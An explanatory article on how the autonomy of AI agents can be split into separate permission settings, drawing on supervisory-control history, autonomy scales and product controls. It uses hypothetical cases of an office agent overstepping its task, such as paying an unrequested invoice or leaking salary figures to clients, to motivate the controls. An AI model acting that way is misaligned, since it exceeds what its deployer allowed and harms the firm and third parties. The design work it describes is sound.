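# Which dimensions of an AI agent's autonomy should be set separately, and by whom

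## Agents, deployers and the idea of adjustable autonomy

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act. A plain chatbot only returns text, while an agent can also run code, send messages, change files or make payments, often in many steps with nobody watching each one. Whoever deploys an agent has to choose how much of this it may do alone. That choice has several parts, because permission to read a mailbox is separate from permission to spend money. Engineers were dividing control between people and machines long before the present generation of AI.

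Suppose a firm of twenty surveyors gives its office manager an agent with access to the manager's mailbox and calendar, the firm's shared files and a company payment card. The manager asks it to arrange the quarterly meeting with the firm's six largest clients, book a room and lunch, and send everyone the figures beforehand. The agent reads old mail to find the right contacts, compares calendars, writes to six people outside the firm, searches the shared drive, attaches a spreadsheet and pays a deposit on a room. The spreadsheet may have a second sheet with salaries on it, and the deposit may be non-refundable. If the agent comes across an overdue invoice while reading the mail, it could pay that too, though nobody asked it to. Products with much of this access already exist. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lets people connect their own mail and calendar to Claude. When a request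 is made in a shared chat channel, Claude asks before it starts using them.

To send an email or make a payment, the language model at the centre of such an agent produces a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in the details, such as "send mail" with an address, a subject and a text. Ordinary software around the model carries out the call and returns the result, which the model uses to work out its next call. Because the software executes the calls, it can refuse one or hold it until a person has looked at it.

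Several parties have an interest in what an agent does. The provider is the company that builds the model or the agent product. The deployer is the organisation or person that configures the agent and puts it to work for a purpose, which in the example is the surveyors' firm. The user, here the office manager, gives the agent its tasks. Third parties are everyone else the agent's actions affect, such as the clients, the caterer and the colleagues whose salaries are in the spreadsheet. One person can be both deployer and user, such as a self-employed surveyor who installs an agent and then gives it work. In a larger organisation, different people fill these roles, and each controls part of what the agent may do. In Anthropic's business product, an owner decides which groups of staff may link Claude to an outside service, and each member then decides whether to connect a personal account, so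 Claude can access that account only if both agree.

### Able to act and permitted to act

People use the word "autonomy" for two properties, and a system often has one without the other. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes self-sufficiency, an entity's capability to take care of itself, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers, the paper's engineering example, could do more by themselves than their operators let them do. A mistake on Mars would have been very expensive, so a sizeable team of engineers directed the rovers closely.

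Only permission can be set, while ability has to be measured. *Autonomy*, a chapter of an online survey of human-robot interaction, offers one measure for mobile robots, which is how long a person can neglect the robot. The surveyors' firm can find out how well its agent reads a contract by testing it or watching it fail, and it can buy a better model next year, but it can't make the present one more competent by changing a setting. It can grant permission in the morning and withdraw it after lunch, or give the agent access to the calendar but not the card, without changing the agent's competence.

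Changing a permission can also take away an ability. If the firm cancels the payment card, for example, the agent can no longer pay. But the firm gave the agent this ability and can restore it, so for practical purposes it belongs with the permissions.

Ability still matters because it is the main reason to set a permission high or low. Bradshaw and colleagues name an error in each direction. Under-reliance means holding back a machine that is competent for the job, as when a manager must approve every calendar entry and so gains little from having an agent. Over-trust means giving a machine more freedom than its capabilities warrant, as when an agent that cannot tell a refundable rate from a non-refundable one has free use of the card. They add that self-sufficiency always depends on the situation. A thermostat works very well in a living room but would be useless outdoors in Antarctica.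 Likewise, an office agent may be reliable at arranging internal meetings and poor at bargaining with a landlord, so a single permission setting for everything it does will be wrong for at least one of those jobs.

### Where the idea came from

The practice of handing a machine part of a job under stated limits began with remote handling. Around 1945, engineers at Argonne National Laboratory built mechanical arms, now called teleoperators, that let an operator manipulate radioactive material from outside a sealed cell. Navies and oil companies later fitted similar arms to submarines. *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, a paper from the late 1980s by the MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan, describes how signal delay became a problem over longer distances. Radio signals take more than two seconds to reach the Moon and come back, so an operator who steers by the returning picture has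 to move a little, stop and wait. Experiments in the mid-1960s showed this difficulty, and it then arose on a real mission with the lunar lander Surveyor.

Supervisory control was a way to work around the delay. Instead of steering, the operator gives a computer goals, constraints, plans and instructions for contingencies. The remote machine carries out the task using its own sensors and reports its progress and any difficulties. Sheridan likened the arrangement to a human supervisor directing a subordinate. It was also useful when there was no delay, for instance when a mechanical arm was about to drop something and had to react faster than a distant person could. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the approach for underwater search and recovery and became the source of the best-known scale of machine autonomy.

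Designers of office software debated a similar problem in the 1990s. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from two conference debates held that year. Ben Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, defended direct manipulation, his term for interfaces in which people point at visible objects, see the effect at once and can reverse each step. He was mainly concerned with responsibility, and argued that people who understand and control what the computer does will be willing to answer for the result. Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, replied that networks had become too large and changeable for this approach, that most new users had no training, and that the number of tasks kept growing. She argued that overloaded people delegate, just as she would take a car to a mechanic even if the engine had a perfect interface for repairs.

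One of Maes's examples already had separate limits. Her group's Kasbah agents traded second-hand goods, and an owner could instruct one to offer a CD at $12, accept no less than $9 and finish within two months. The agent did the haggling within the price range and deadline the owner had set.

By the end, the two sides were closer than the title suggests. Maes agreed that agents need a good interface beside them and that users must never feel out of control, while Shneiderman accepted adaptive machinery under the surface as long as users could predict what they saw. At the second debate, a colleague took photographs with Shneiderman's autofocus camera without knowing that it focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame, and almost all were unusable. Shneiderman took part of the blame for giving poor instructions, thought the photographer might bear some as the direct user, and suggested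 that the manufacturer might too, for a design that gave too little feedback. Deployer, user and provider might divide the blame for an agent's mistake today in roughly the same way.

Mixed initiative, meaning interaction in which either the person or the machine may take the next step, came out of this dispute. *Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (Hearst, 1999) described it as a flexible strategy in which each side contributes what it does best at the most appropriate time. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) presented a working example from Microsoft Research, Horvitz's program LookOut. It analysed each message a user opened in Outlook and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that estimate and the likely benefits and drawbacks, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the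 user to correct and save. The user could also switch the program to a manual mode, in which it acted only after a click. LookOut therefore had two kinds of control: the user picked the mode, and within the automated modes the program's estimates determined whether it asked.

Adjustable autonomy developed in parallel, among people who built robots, spacecraft software and teams of software agents. It allows the range of decisions a machine may take alone to change while the machine is in use. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) lists intelligent homes, office coordination, electronic commerce and long space missions among its early applications, and describes the authors' own system, the Electric Elves, which assisted a research group with its daily business. The basic event in all of these is a transfer of control, in which a decision passes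 between machine and person. It is hard to determine when a transfer should happen, because the person often knows better, but interrupting them takes up their time and they may not answer. *Adjustable Autonomy Challenges in Personal Assistant Agents* (Maheswaran, Tambe and colleagues, 2003) describes the same problem for the personal assistant, which has to choose whether it, its user or another agent should make a decision when action is due.

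The fields of mixed initiative and adjustable autonomy overlap but differ in emphasis. An office manager and an agent taking turns to improve the wording of an invitation is an example of mixed initiative. If the firm suspends the agent's use of the card for a fortnight when the manager goes on holiday, it is adjusting the agent's autonomy.

The term "adjustable autonomy" does not specify who does the adjusting. Scerri and colleagues defined the field in terms of agents that vary their own autonomy. They also let users overrule the agent's reasoning with constraints that could forbid an action, require one, or reserve a decision for the user.

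### Allow, ask and never

Constraints of that sort are now everyday product controls, commonly with three values: *allow* (the agent acts without checking), *ask* (it requests approval first) and *never* (it does not act). A setting is a control that fixes one of these values for one kind of action. Anthropic labels the values "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked", and an organisation can pick one for each tool or for a whole category, such as the tools that write or delete. It can let Claude search and summarise mail but not send any, or read files in Google Drive without creating or editing them. The values resemble LookOut's three responses, but LookOut chose a response for each message, whereas a person chooses a setting beforehand and it applies regardless of what the agent estimates.

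The surveyors might let the agent read mail and add calendar entries, have it ask before it writes to a client or pays for anything, and never let it delete a file. They could not set these rules in a product that has only one mode for all actions. If the mode is *ask*, the manager has to approve every mail the agent opens while arranging one lunch. If it is *allow*, the agent can spend money and delete files without asking. Adding a third mode would not help, because it would also apply to every action.

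Real products combine the two methods. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has modes ranging from a manual one, which submits every action for review, to one that bypasses permission prompts. Anthropic describes the mode as a baseline to which a deployer can add rules for particular tools. A rule that denies a tool applies in every mode, including the one that bypasses prompts. Claude Code applies these rules outside the model. According to Anthropic, instructions in a prompt affect what Claude tries to do but don't change what Claude Code allows.

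*Ask* is the least definite of the three values, because approvals vary in scope. In Anthropic's browser extension, a user can approve a single action, in which case Claude asks again before the next one, or grant a standing permission for the whole website. Even with a standing permission, Anthropic has Claude ask before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorisation on any website.

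A setting for each tool is still not quite a setting for each dimension, meaning each respect in which someone can widen or narrow an agent's freedom while the others stay fixed. Spending, for example, seems to be a natural dimension, but it can happen through more than one tool. If the surveyors' agent is blocked from using the card, it can still use the mail tool to accept a caterer's quote, which leaves the firm owing the same money. A product's list of tools is therefore a poor guide to what needs its own control.

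The main dimensions of an agent's autonomy that are candidates for separate settings are starting work unasked, contacting other people, reading and disclosing private information, spending money, and doing things that nobody can undo. More settings are not automatically better, since someone has to understand each one and choose its value.

Each setting could be controlled by the provider, the deployer, the user, a regulator or the agent itself. In Anthropic's controls for connected services, the organisation's choice applies to everyone in it, and individual users cannot override it. Such a limit is a ceiling if the parties below may tighten it but not loosen it. There are reasons for different parties to set the ceilings for different dimensions. The office manager probably knows best which caterer to trust, the firm will have to pay the bill, and the colleagues whose salaries are in the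 spreadsheet have no access to the settings.

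## One scale of autonomy or several separate settings

Engineers have long described a machine's autonomy with a single number. A rating of level 3 out of 5 gives a rough idea of how much a system does alone and allows a quick comparison with other systems. If one number were enough for an AI agent, the surveyors' firm could pick a level and would not need separate controls for mail, files and the payment card.

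### Three scales

The best-known scale came out of Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 work on undersea machines. It has ten levels, which *Autonomy* lists in full:

1. The person does everything without help.
2. The computer sets out all the options.
3. The computer cuts the options down to a few.
4. The computer recommends one option.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
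6. The computer acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time.
7. The computer acts and always tells the person afterwards.
8. The computer acts and tells the person only on request.
9. The computer acts and decides for itself whether to tell the person.
10. The computer decides everything and takes no account of the person.

The scale works well for a single decision. Suppose the surveyors' agent needs a room for the client meeting. At level 3 it offers the manager a shortlist. At level 5 it books its preferred room once the manager clicks to approve, at level 6 it books at noon unless the manager objects first, and at level 7 it books and then sends a note. These distinctions are finer than *allow*, *ask* and *never*. *Ask* is level 5, but *allow* could mean anything from level 7 to level 10, and the manager may care a good deal whether the agent reports back. Level 6,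 where silence counts as consent after a delay, matches none of the three values.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. Its five levels cast the user as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The paper illustrates them with one agent, one set of tools and one request, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. An operator plans the research, while the agent suggests search queries and summarises reports on request. A collaborator edits the agent's plan, keeps some of the tasks and can take over the agent's work at any time. A consultant gives feedback and preferences but may be unable to take over directly. An approver steps in only for consequential decisions, and an observer watches and can stop the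 agent in an emergency. The model and tools are the same throughout, so the developer can choose any of the five levels for an equally capable agent.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale of five Allowed Autonomy Levels from ExxonMobil, where reviewers must approve agents before the company uses them. At A1 the agent performs one bounded task each time a person invokes it, and at A2 it gives advice that people may act on. At A3 it carries out multi-step tasks under supervision. At A4 people set the goal and constraints but don't approve individual steps, even irreversible ones. At A5 people set only policies, and the agent has standing authority to make decisions within them. The paper's labels for the human role, from A1 to A5, are "hands on", "instructions on", "eyes on", "mind on" and "mind off".

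A reviewer using this scheme first rates the agent's technical ability on a parallel scale, which sets the highest autonomy level it could be given. The reviewer then decides whether the risk at that level is acceptable and, if not, considers a lower one. If the risk is too high even at A1, the company should redesign the application before deploying it.

### What one number is good for

Zheng and colleagues kept the number of levels small for practical reasons. Lawyers and risk staff review agents alongside engineers. Two reviewers looking at similar systems should reach the same answer, but people apply a complicated framework inconsistently or ignore it. Levels that describe who makes the decisions also remain usable as models improve, unlike levels tied to a particular model's abilities.

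Organisations can also use a single number to tell each other how autonomous an agent is. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, which an independent body would issue to an agent's developer. A company thinking of connecting its agent to someone else's could learn from the certificate how much human involvement to expect.

A single number may be enough for an agent that does only one kind of job. If the surveyors had an agent that only formatted meeting notes, the manager would have little to decide beyond whether to check the result.

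### Where one number fails

A single level of autonomy describes an agent poorly when the agent does several kinds of work. *Autonomy* reports an observation by Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman that a level best describes a subtask, and that a level for a whole system is an average. Suppose the surveyors' agent reads calendars without telling anyone (level 10), recommends a room (level 4) and pays the deposit after approval (level 5). The average is a little over 6, but at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto an action, which this agent never offers.

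A level can also cover several different safeguards, so a manager who knows only an agent's level may not know which safeguard it has. At ExxonMobil's A3, an agent's actions must have a person's approval, be reversible, or have some other means of limiting the damage. One A3 agent might ask for approval before every payment, while another never asks but can only change files with a saved earlier version. Zheng and colleagues warn that reversibility depends heavily on the application, since a coding agent's change to a source repository can be reversed but a command to an industrial chemical process cannot.

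An early remedy was to apply the scale separately to each stage of work. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan (who had helped create the original scale) and Wickens divided work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The surveyors' agent could have a high level for collecting and ranking everyone's free dates, and a low one for choosing the date. But the stages don't allow different levels for making a payment and sending an email, because both are part of carrying out an action.

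In *Dimensions of Adjustable Autonomy and Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (2004), Bradshaw and colleagues described four things that can change: an agent's permissions (what it may do), its obligations (what it must do), its possibilities (what the circumstances allow) and its capabilities (what it is able to do). They denied that autonomy forms a single continuum from less to more. Suppose a surveying firm lets its agent pay deposits without asking but requires it to report each payment by five o'clock. The agent now has both more permissions and more obligations. There is no good answer to whether it has become more autonomous overall, and the firm doesn't need one to decide about deposits and reports.

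### The 2018 dispute over levels

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, debated whether to keep levels of automation in a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. David Kaber, an engineer who had helped to develop a later set of levels, opened the issue with a qualified defence of them. Kaber accepted that experiments on levels had given inconsistent results and asked for more detailed levels, each with a description of how people perform, how hard they work and how well they follow events.

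In the sharpest reply, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning wanted the field at least to consider giving up levels of automation. They reported two of Kaber's reasons for keeping levels, that they are handy and that researchers have nothing better to offer designers. They answered that a handy model that predicts poorly isn't much use in safety-critical design, and that a theory can be wrong before anyone has a replacement.

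A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments and found regular effects of automation on human performance, but only four had participants who weren't students. Jamieson and Skraaning listed the results of those four experiments alongside their own, which tested licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator. Twelve of their fifteen rank correlations between the degree of automation and people's performance, workload or awareness of the situation are zero. Among the nuclear operators, awareness improved as automation increased, the reverse of the laboratory pattern. The ranking method counted only statistically significant differences, so a zero may reflect a small sample. This weakens the evidence against levels of automation, but the results still show that there was little evidence for levels in expert settings.

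They also described practitioners' attempts to use levels. According to a 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, several airlines' policies at first defined levels of automation as a strict hierarchy, but the airlines concluded with experience that no such hierarchy existed. Pilots can select the autopilot, the flight director and the autothrottle independently, so the airlines changed their policies to let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop of petroleum engineers, a speaker from the drilling company Schlumberger asked whether anyone there found levels useful. Nobody did, although the engineers' technical section had been studying them for five or six meetings.

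Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argued that simplifying some parts of the stages-and-levels model and elaborating others could meet some of Kaber's concerns. Endsley, in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, keeps the level of automation as one design choice, along with which function to automate and when the level should change. Sheridan doubted that dividing work between people and machines could be made a science. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* quotes him as saying that the design of large systems will remain mostly a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error".

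Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, later assigned most of the contributors' methods to stages of the design process. In this scheme, designers use levels at the concept stage, when they are working out which divisions of labour are feasible, and more detailed methods as the system takes shape. According to Kaber, Mary Cummings, one of the contributors, had thought levels useful for classifying systems but not for designing them.

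Most of this dispute was about whether a level predicts how well people will perform, but a scale that doesn't predict performance can still be a convenient label. The airlines' experience is more relevant to AI agents because it concerned how controls are set. Once pilots could vary the features independently, a policy written in levels no longer described what they were doing. However, pilots train for years to combine those features, and an office manager setting up an agent won't have that training.

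### Separating the action from the supervision

Recent work on AI agents mostly keeps a scale of autonomy but adds separate dimensions alongside it. Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as an agent's capacity to form an intention and carry it out. In practice, agency depends on the agent's tools. An agent that runs all day in the background with nobody watching, but can only call a calculator, has more autonomy and less agency than one that has many tools but keeps stopping for feedback. Their five user roles therefore measure only autonomy.

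*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) divides agency into five levels as well, from reasoning over supplied text to making payments and final submissions that are hard to undo. In the resulting grid, a program that scans new legislation all day and posts summaries to an internal page is high on autonomy and low on agency. A tool that updates official records one step at a time, and only on a person's command, is low on autonomy and high on agency. Safin and Balta consider both workable in regulated settings. They also propose adjusting each axis differently. Adding a fixed checkpoint where the agent always pauses for a person reduces autonomy, while removing a tool or turning a final submission into a draft reduces agency.

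They object, though, to treating the two as independent choices. The less often a person checks the agent's work, the fewer errors that person can catch, so an agent left alone can safely have only the powers it handles reliably. This is compatible with separate controls. If the surveyors stop reviewing the agent's mail, they can shorten the list of people it may write to, and they need two controls to give it more freedom in one respect and less in the other.

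The most detailed division of actions comes from banking. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a standard statement of what a financial agent may do, which a bank or an independent assessor could then test. They write its scope as S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C) for a deployment D. T is a tier of autonomy, O is the setting in which the agent works, A⁺ and A⁻ are the kinds of action it may and may not take, and C is the set of controls around it. The single number survives as T, one of five terms. For A⁺ and A⁻ the authors distinguish twelve classes of action:

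| Class of action | Examples | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read | Looking up transactions or case files | Not applicable |
| 2. Analyse | Scoring, simulating, reconciling in memory | Not applicable |
| 3. Draft for a person | Emails, code, draft filings | Full |
| 4. Recommend or route | Proposing an outcome, escalating a case | Full |
| 5. Write internally | Case notes, tickets | Reversible |
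| 6. Submit internally | Merging code, closing a case | Partial |
| 7. Communicate externally | Notifying a customer, publishing | Difficult |
| 8. Transact within bounds | Blocking a card, trading within a cancellation window | Partial |
| 9. Move funds | Releasing a wire transfer | None |
| 10. File with a regulator | Reporting suspicious activity | None, with legal effect |
| 11. Change access or infrastructure | Altering permissions, deploying software | None, and it increases other risks |
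| 12. Delegate | Creating sub-agents, passing on credentials | Extends the agent's own reach |

On this axis alone, Hsu and colleagues rank a fully autonomous agent that can only read as less risky than a copilot that drafts a wire transfer for the user to approve with one click. Sheridan and Verplank's scale would reverse the order, with the reading agent near level 10 and the copilot at level 5. The copilot's user must approve every transfer, but one careless click sends money that the bank can't recover.

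The ranking is a judgement about consequences, but the table leaves out a major one, data leaks. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that access to sensitive data can make a read-only agent considerably more dangerous, and they record the data's sensitivity separately, as one of six modifiers that accompany the autonomy tier. An agent that opens the surveyors' salary sheet is only reading, but the danger depends largely on what it can do with the contents.

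The twelve classes don't form a perfect scale either. External communication is hard to reverse, yet it comes before bounded transactions, some of which a bank can cancel. This does little harm, because a deployer lists the permitted and prohibited classes and doesn't have to choose a cut-off point. For example, a bank can let an agent block a stolen card immediately but forbid it to write to the customer.

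### Four conditions for a separate setting

Designers who replace the single scale with separate settings need some way to limit how many they create. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2010) cites a list by the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi of eleven respects in which an agent can be autonomous, including information, interpretation, planning, monitoring and skill. Castelfranchi held that any resource or power an agent needs to perceive and act defines a possible dimension. That may be right as a description, but nobody could build a control for every dimension.

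The arguments over scales suggest four conditions that a dimension should meet before it gets its own setting:

1. Someone can change it while the agent's other freedoms stay as they are.
2. Its failures cause a distinct kind of harm.
3. Something outside the model can enforce it at an identifiable point.
4. The person who sets it understands it, and would sometimes choose a different value for it than for the rest.

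Airlines found separate variation in their cockpits, and two controls that cannot vary separately are one control. The condition about harm keeps designers from adding several controls that guard against the same loss. Enforcement matters because an instruction in a prompt does not block any action by itself. The condition about choice is there because reviewers need controls they can use. If everyone who sets two controls gives them the same value, a designer can merge them without losing anything.

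Card payments clearly qualify as a separate setting. A surveying firm can block the card while the agent goes on reading mail and arranging meetings. The harm is a measurable loss of money, and the payment software or card issuer can refuse a charge whatever the model decides. Any manager can understand a £200 limit, and many would let an agent write to clients freely but want to approve each payment. This conclusion applies only to card payments, not to other commitments such as accepting a caterer's quote by email.

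Castelfranchi's autonomy of interpretation does not work as a separate setting. How freely an agent reads its instructions matters a great deal. If the manager writes "invite the usual people", the agent may choose the wrong six clients. But the harm from a misreading depends on what the agent does next, which may be to misdirect a letter, waste a deposit or delete a file. The misreading also happens inside the model, so the surrounding software has no separate tool call to hold back. Few managers could say what they wanted from an interpretation setting of "medium". The firm does better to control the letters, payments and deletions, and to have the agent ask when an instruction is unclear.

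The same conditions rule out some of the twelve banking classes as settings for an ordinary office. A bank's staff know the difference between writing a case note and closing a case, and its systems already grant the two rights separately. But the surveyors' manager would probably set both to the same value.

### The burden on users and the problem of combinations

Even a few separate settings are harder to choose than a single level. Five settings with three values each allow 3⁵, or 243, combinations, and one for each of the twelve action classes would allow 3¹², or 531,441. The person choosing makes only five choices in the first case, but has to foresee how they will work together. More settings won't by themselves help the many users who start with a poor understanding of the agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, report a study by Shome and colleagues in which participants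 were unsure what an agent could do and what their own role was, and some misunderstood when they had to take over.

The burden is a good reason to limit the number of settings and to do most of the setup for users. The surveyors' firm can fix the payment limit once for all its staff. A provider can offer named presets, such as "cautious", that fill in every setting and let the user change individual ones. A preset keeps much of the convenience of a single level if people can see the values behind its name. Otherwise, one product's "cautious" agent could ask before it pays while another's asks before it writes to anybody, and a user who switched products would discover the difference by accident.

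Combined actions are harder to handle, and some involve several dimensions in one step. An agent that orders a gift for a client's home, for example, spends money, contacts a shop and discloses an address. The software can apply the strictest of the relevant settings, so if disclosure is set to *ask*, the agent must ask before placing the order even if it may spend the money freely.

That rule doesn't help when every step is permitted but the sequence causes harm. The surveyors might allow the agent to read the shared drive and to email clients, both for good reasons, and it could then copy a figure from the salary sheet into a client's email. With several agents, this kind of harm can occur even if no single agent has the power to cause it. In an example from Hsu and colleagues, one agent retrieves data, a second constructs a transaction and a third submits it. They propose listing the combined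 action as a power of the whole system, recording the points at which a control could interrupt it, and testing the agents together.

A single level wouldn't solve this either, since one low enough to prevent the leak would also hold up harmless letters. With separate settings, the firm can link two of them with a rule that changes outgoing mail from *allow* to *ask* for the rest of the task once the agent has opened a confidential file. The software then has to keep track of what the agent has read as well as what it is about to do.

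## When an agent may start or extend work unasked

While the surveyors' agent is searching old mail for client addresses, it comes across an overdue invoice. It could ignore the invoice, mention it to the manager, fill in the payment and leave it for approval, or pay it. A spending limit determines only whether the agent may pay, not whether it should be dealing with invoices at all when its task is to book a lunch.

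A firm may want to grant an agent one of three freedoms without the others. The first is to start a task that nobody requested, prompted by a schedule, an event or a guess about the user's wishes. The second is to add steps to a task that the user did request. The third is to work for a long time without anyone checking. The surveyors might let their agent work all night on the quarterly figures but on nothing else, or let it propose new tasks every morning but require approval after each step.

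*Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) separates two of these for programming agents. It uses "autonomy" for acting without supervision and "proactivity" for deciding whether and when to act without a prompt. Its prototype can respond to what it observes with a notification, a question, a draft or silence. All three freedoms have intermediate values of this kind between *never* and *allow*:

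| Value | Starting a task | Adding steps | Continuing unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | Waits for a request | Does only what the user asked | Stops after every step |
| Suggest | Offers to chase an unpaid bill | Books the lunch, then mentions the invoice | Stops at agreed points and proposes what to do next |
| Draft | Writes the reminder but doesn't send it | Prepares the payment for approval | Works to the end, but only on copies |
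| Act | Sends the reminder | Pays the invoice and reports it | Runs until the job is finished |

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do et al., 2026) uses three levels, "prepare", "suggest" and "execute", ordered by how far the agent proceeds on its own. At the "prepare" level, the agent only gathers or organises material, without presenting it or changing anything. But preparation can still have drawbacks. To draft a reminder, the agent has to read the client's file, and forty unwanted drafts take someone a morning to review.

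### Horvitz's rule for acting on a guess

An agent that acts on guesses will sometimes guess wrong. LookOut, Horvitz's scheduling program, accounts for this by comparing the expected utility of acting with that of doing nothing. An option's expected utility is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are.

Let p be the probability that the user wants the service, given the evidence, which for LookOut was the text of the message. Each option has one value if the user wants the service and another if not:

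- Expected utility of acting = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)
- Expected utility of doing nothing = p × u(nothing, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(nothing, unwanted)

These are equal at a threshold probability, p\*. To find it, let the gain be what a wanted action adds over doing nothing, u(act, wanted) − u(nothing, wanted). Let the loss be what an unwanted action costs compared with doing nothing, u(nothing, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted). At the threshold p × gain = (1 − p) × loss, so:

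p\* = loss ÷ (gain + loss)

Suppose doing nothing is worth 0, a wanted action 1 and an unwanted one −2. Acting then has a higher expected value than doing nothing when p, the probability that the action is wanted, is above 2/3.

Horvitz also let the program ask. Asking takes up the user's time, so it is usually worth less than a wanted action, but it does less harm than an unwanted action. If asking is worth 0.6 when the user wants the service and −0.2 when not, its expected utility is 0.8p − 0.2, which is above zero once p exceeds 0.25. The expected utility of acting is 3p − 2, which is higher than that of asking once p exceeds 1.8 ÷ 2.2, or about 0.82. The agent should therefore stay silent below 0.25, ask between 0.25 and 0.82, and act above that. The threshold of 2/3 no longer matters, because asking is the best option there.

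If a wrong act has a utility of −10 instead of −2, the expected utility of acting becomes 11p − 10, and the upper threshold rises to about 0.96. The lower threshold stays at 0.25 because it depends only on the values of asking and doing nothing. A wrong calendar entry, which the manager can delete, might have a utility of −2, while paying a bill that the firm disputes might have a utility of −10. An agent that is 90% sure should add the entry but ask about the bill.

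The thresholds also change with circumstances. Horvitz noted that the threshold for acting rises when the user is deep in another task, because an unwanted interruption then does more harm, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because inaction then does more harm. LookOut's users could enter their own values for the outcomes or set the two thresholds directly. They could also fix how long the program waited before offering help. By default it waited longer after a long message, because Horvitz had found from timing data that people wanted more time to read one. When LookOut could not identify a day for the meeting, it showed the whole week instead of guessing.

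### What the rule needs

LookOut's task was unusually easy: it had to detect only one goal, scheduling, in one program. Its developers trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar, and it kept learning by recording whether the user opened the calendar after reading a message. A general office agent has no fixed list of goals to detect, and it seldom has a record of what users would have wanted when they didn't ask.

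The values are as hard to obtain as the probabilities, because they differ between users and from moment to moment. Horvitz's rule also includes only the value to the user, so it leaves out the effect on a client who receives an unwanted letter unless someone adds a term for third parties.

The estimates are even harder to get right when a mistake would be serious. If a wrong act scores −100 in the example above, the agent should act only when p is above 0.996. At that level about one guess in 250 is wrong, and a designer would need thousands of comparable cases to check that the agent's estimates were that good. For such actions a fixed *ask* or *never* setting is safer than a threshold. *Proactive Memory for Event-Driven LLM Agents* (2026) similarly treats a predicted need as a proposal and requires separate authorisation for any consequential action.

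Current models are not good at judging how much a user wants done without approval. Oh and colleagues tested 23 combinations of model and agent software on ten simulated scenarios, each lasting seven to ten days, with simulated users who differed in this preference. The best model, Claude Opus 5, matched the user's preference 52.4% of the time, and the others matched it 39% to 51% of the time. The main tests ran with the models' extended reasoning switched off. Turning it up for one GPT model improved the quality of its work but hardly changed how often it matched users' preferences.

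Models also differ widely in their timing. In *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026), a simulated user directly accepted 72.1% of the proposals from a Claude model but only 16.0% of those from a Gemma model. Most of the Gemma model's proposals came too early, before the user had read the message they were about.

### How people respond to unasked help

Most studies with real people have tested programming assistants that suggest changes, so they say more about interruption than about agents that act.

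Unasked suggestions can be useful. In *Need Help?* (2024), 65 students wrote code for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and for 20 minutes with one of three versions that also volunteered suggestions. The percentage of test cases passed was 11.6% to 18% higher with the volunteering versions. However, only those versions could see the students' code, so some of the gain may have come from that access.

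The design affected students' opinions much more than it affected their results. Two versions normally waited 20 seconds between suggestions. Of the students who used the simpler one, 90% preferred it to the ordinary assistant. The other could also preview its edits in the students' code, and 80% of its users preferred it to the ordinary assistant. The third version waited only five seconds, showed more suggestions at once and had less guidance in the model's instructions. Its users still passed more tests than with the ordinary assistant, but only 47% preferred it.

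In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), Pu, Lazaro and colleagues gave 18 programmers three assistants in turn. One responded only to prompts, one also stepped in unasked, and one did the same but used a cursor to show where it was working. The programmers rated their disruption at 1.6, 4.6 and 3.8 respectively on a seven-point scale. The difference between the two that stepped in was not statistically significant, nor were the differences in completion time across all three. Of 398 unasked interventions, the programmers took up 53%, ignored or missed 35% and found 12% disruptive.

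Timing explained much of the variation. Programmers took up two-thirds of the interventions that came just after they had run their program. Interventions during a pause worked badly because people who had stopped typing were often thinking hard, though the designers had expected them to have attention to spare.

*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern from a five-day field study of 15 professional developers. The developers opened 52% of the assistant's offers to review their work after a commit, which is when a developer saves a finished piece of work. When the assistant offered more help after they had rejected an AI edit, they opened 31% of the offers and dismissed 62%. These moments differ in more than timing, since someone who has just rejected an edit has a reason to reject the next. Opening an offer is also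 a weak sign that it was useful, and only 27% of the developers rated the suggestions as reliable.

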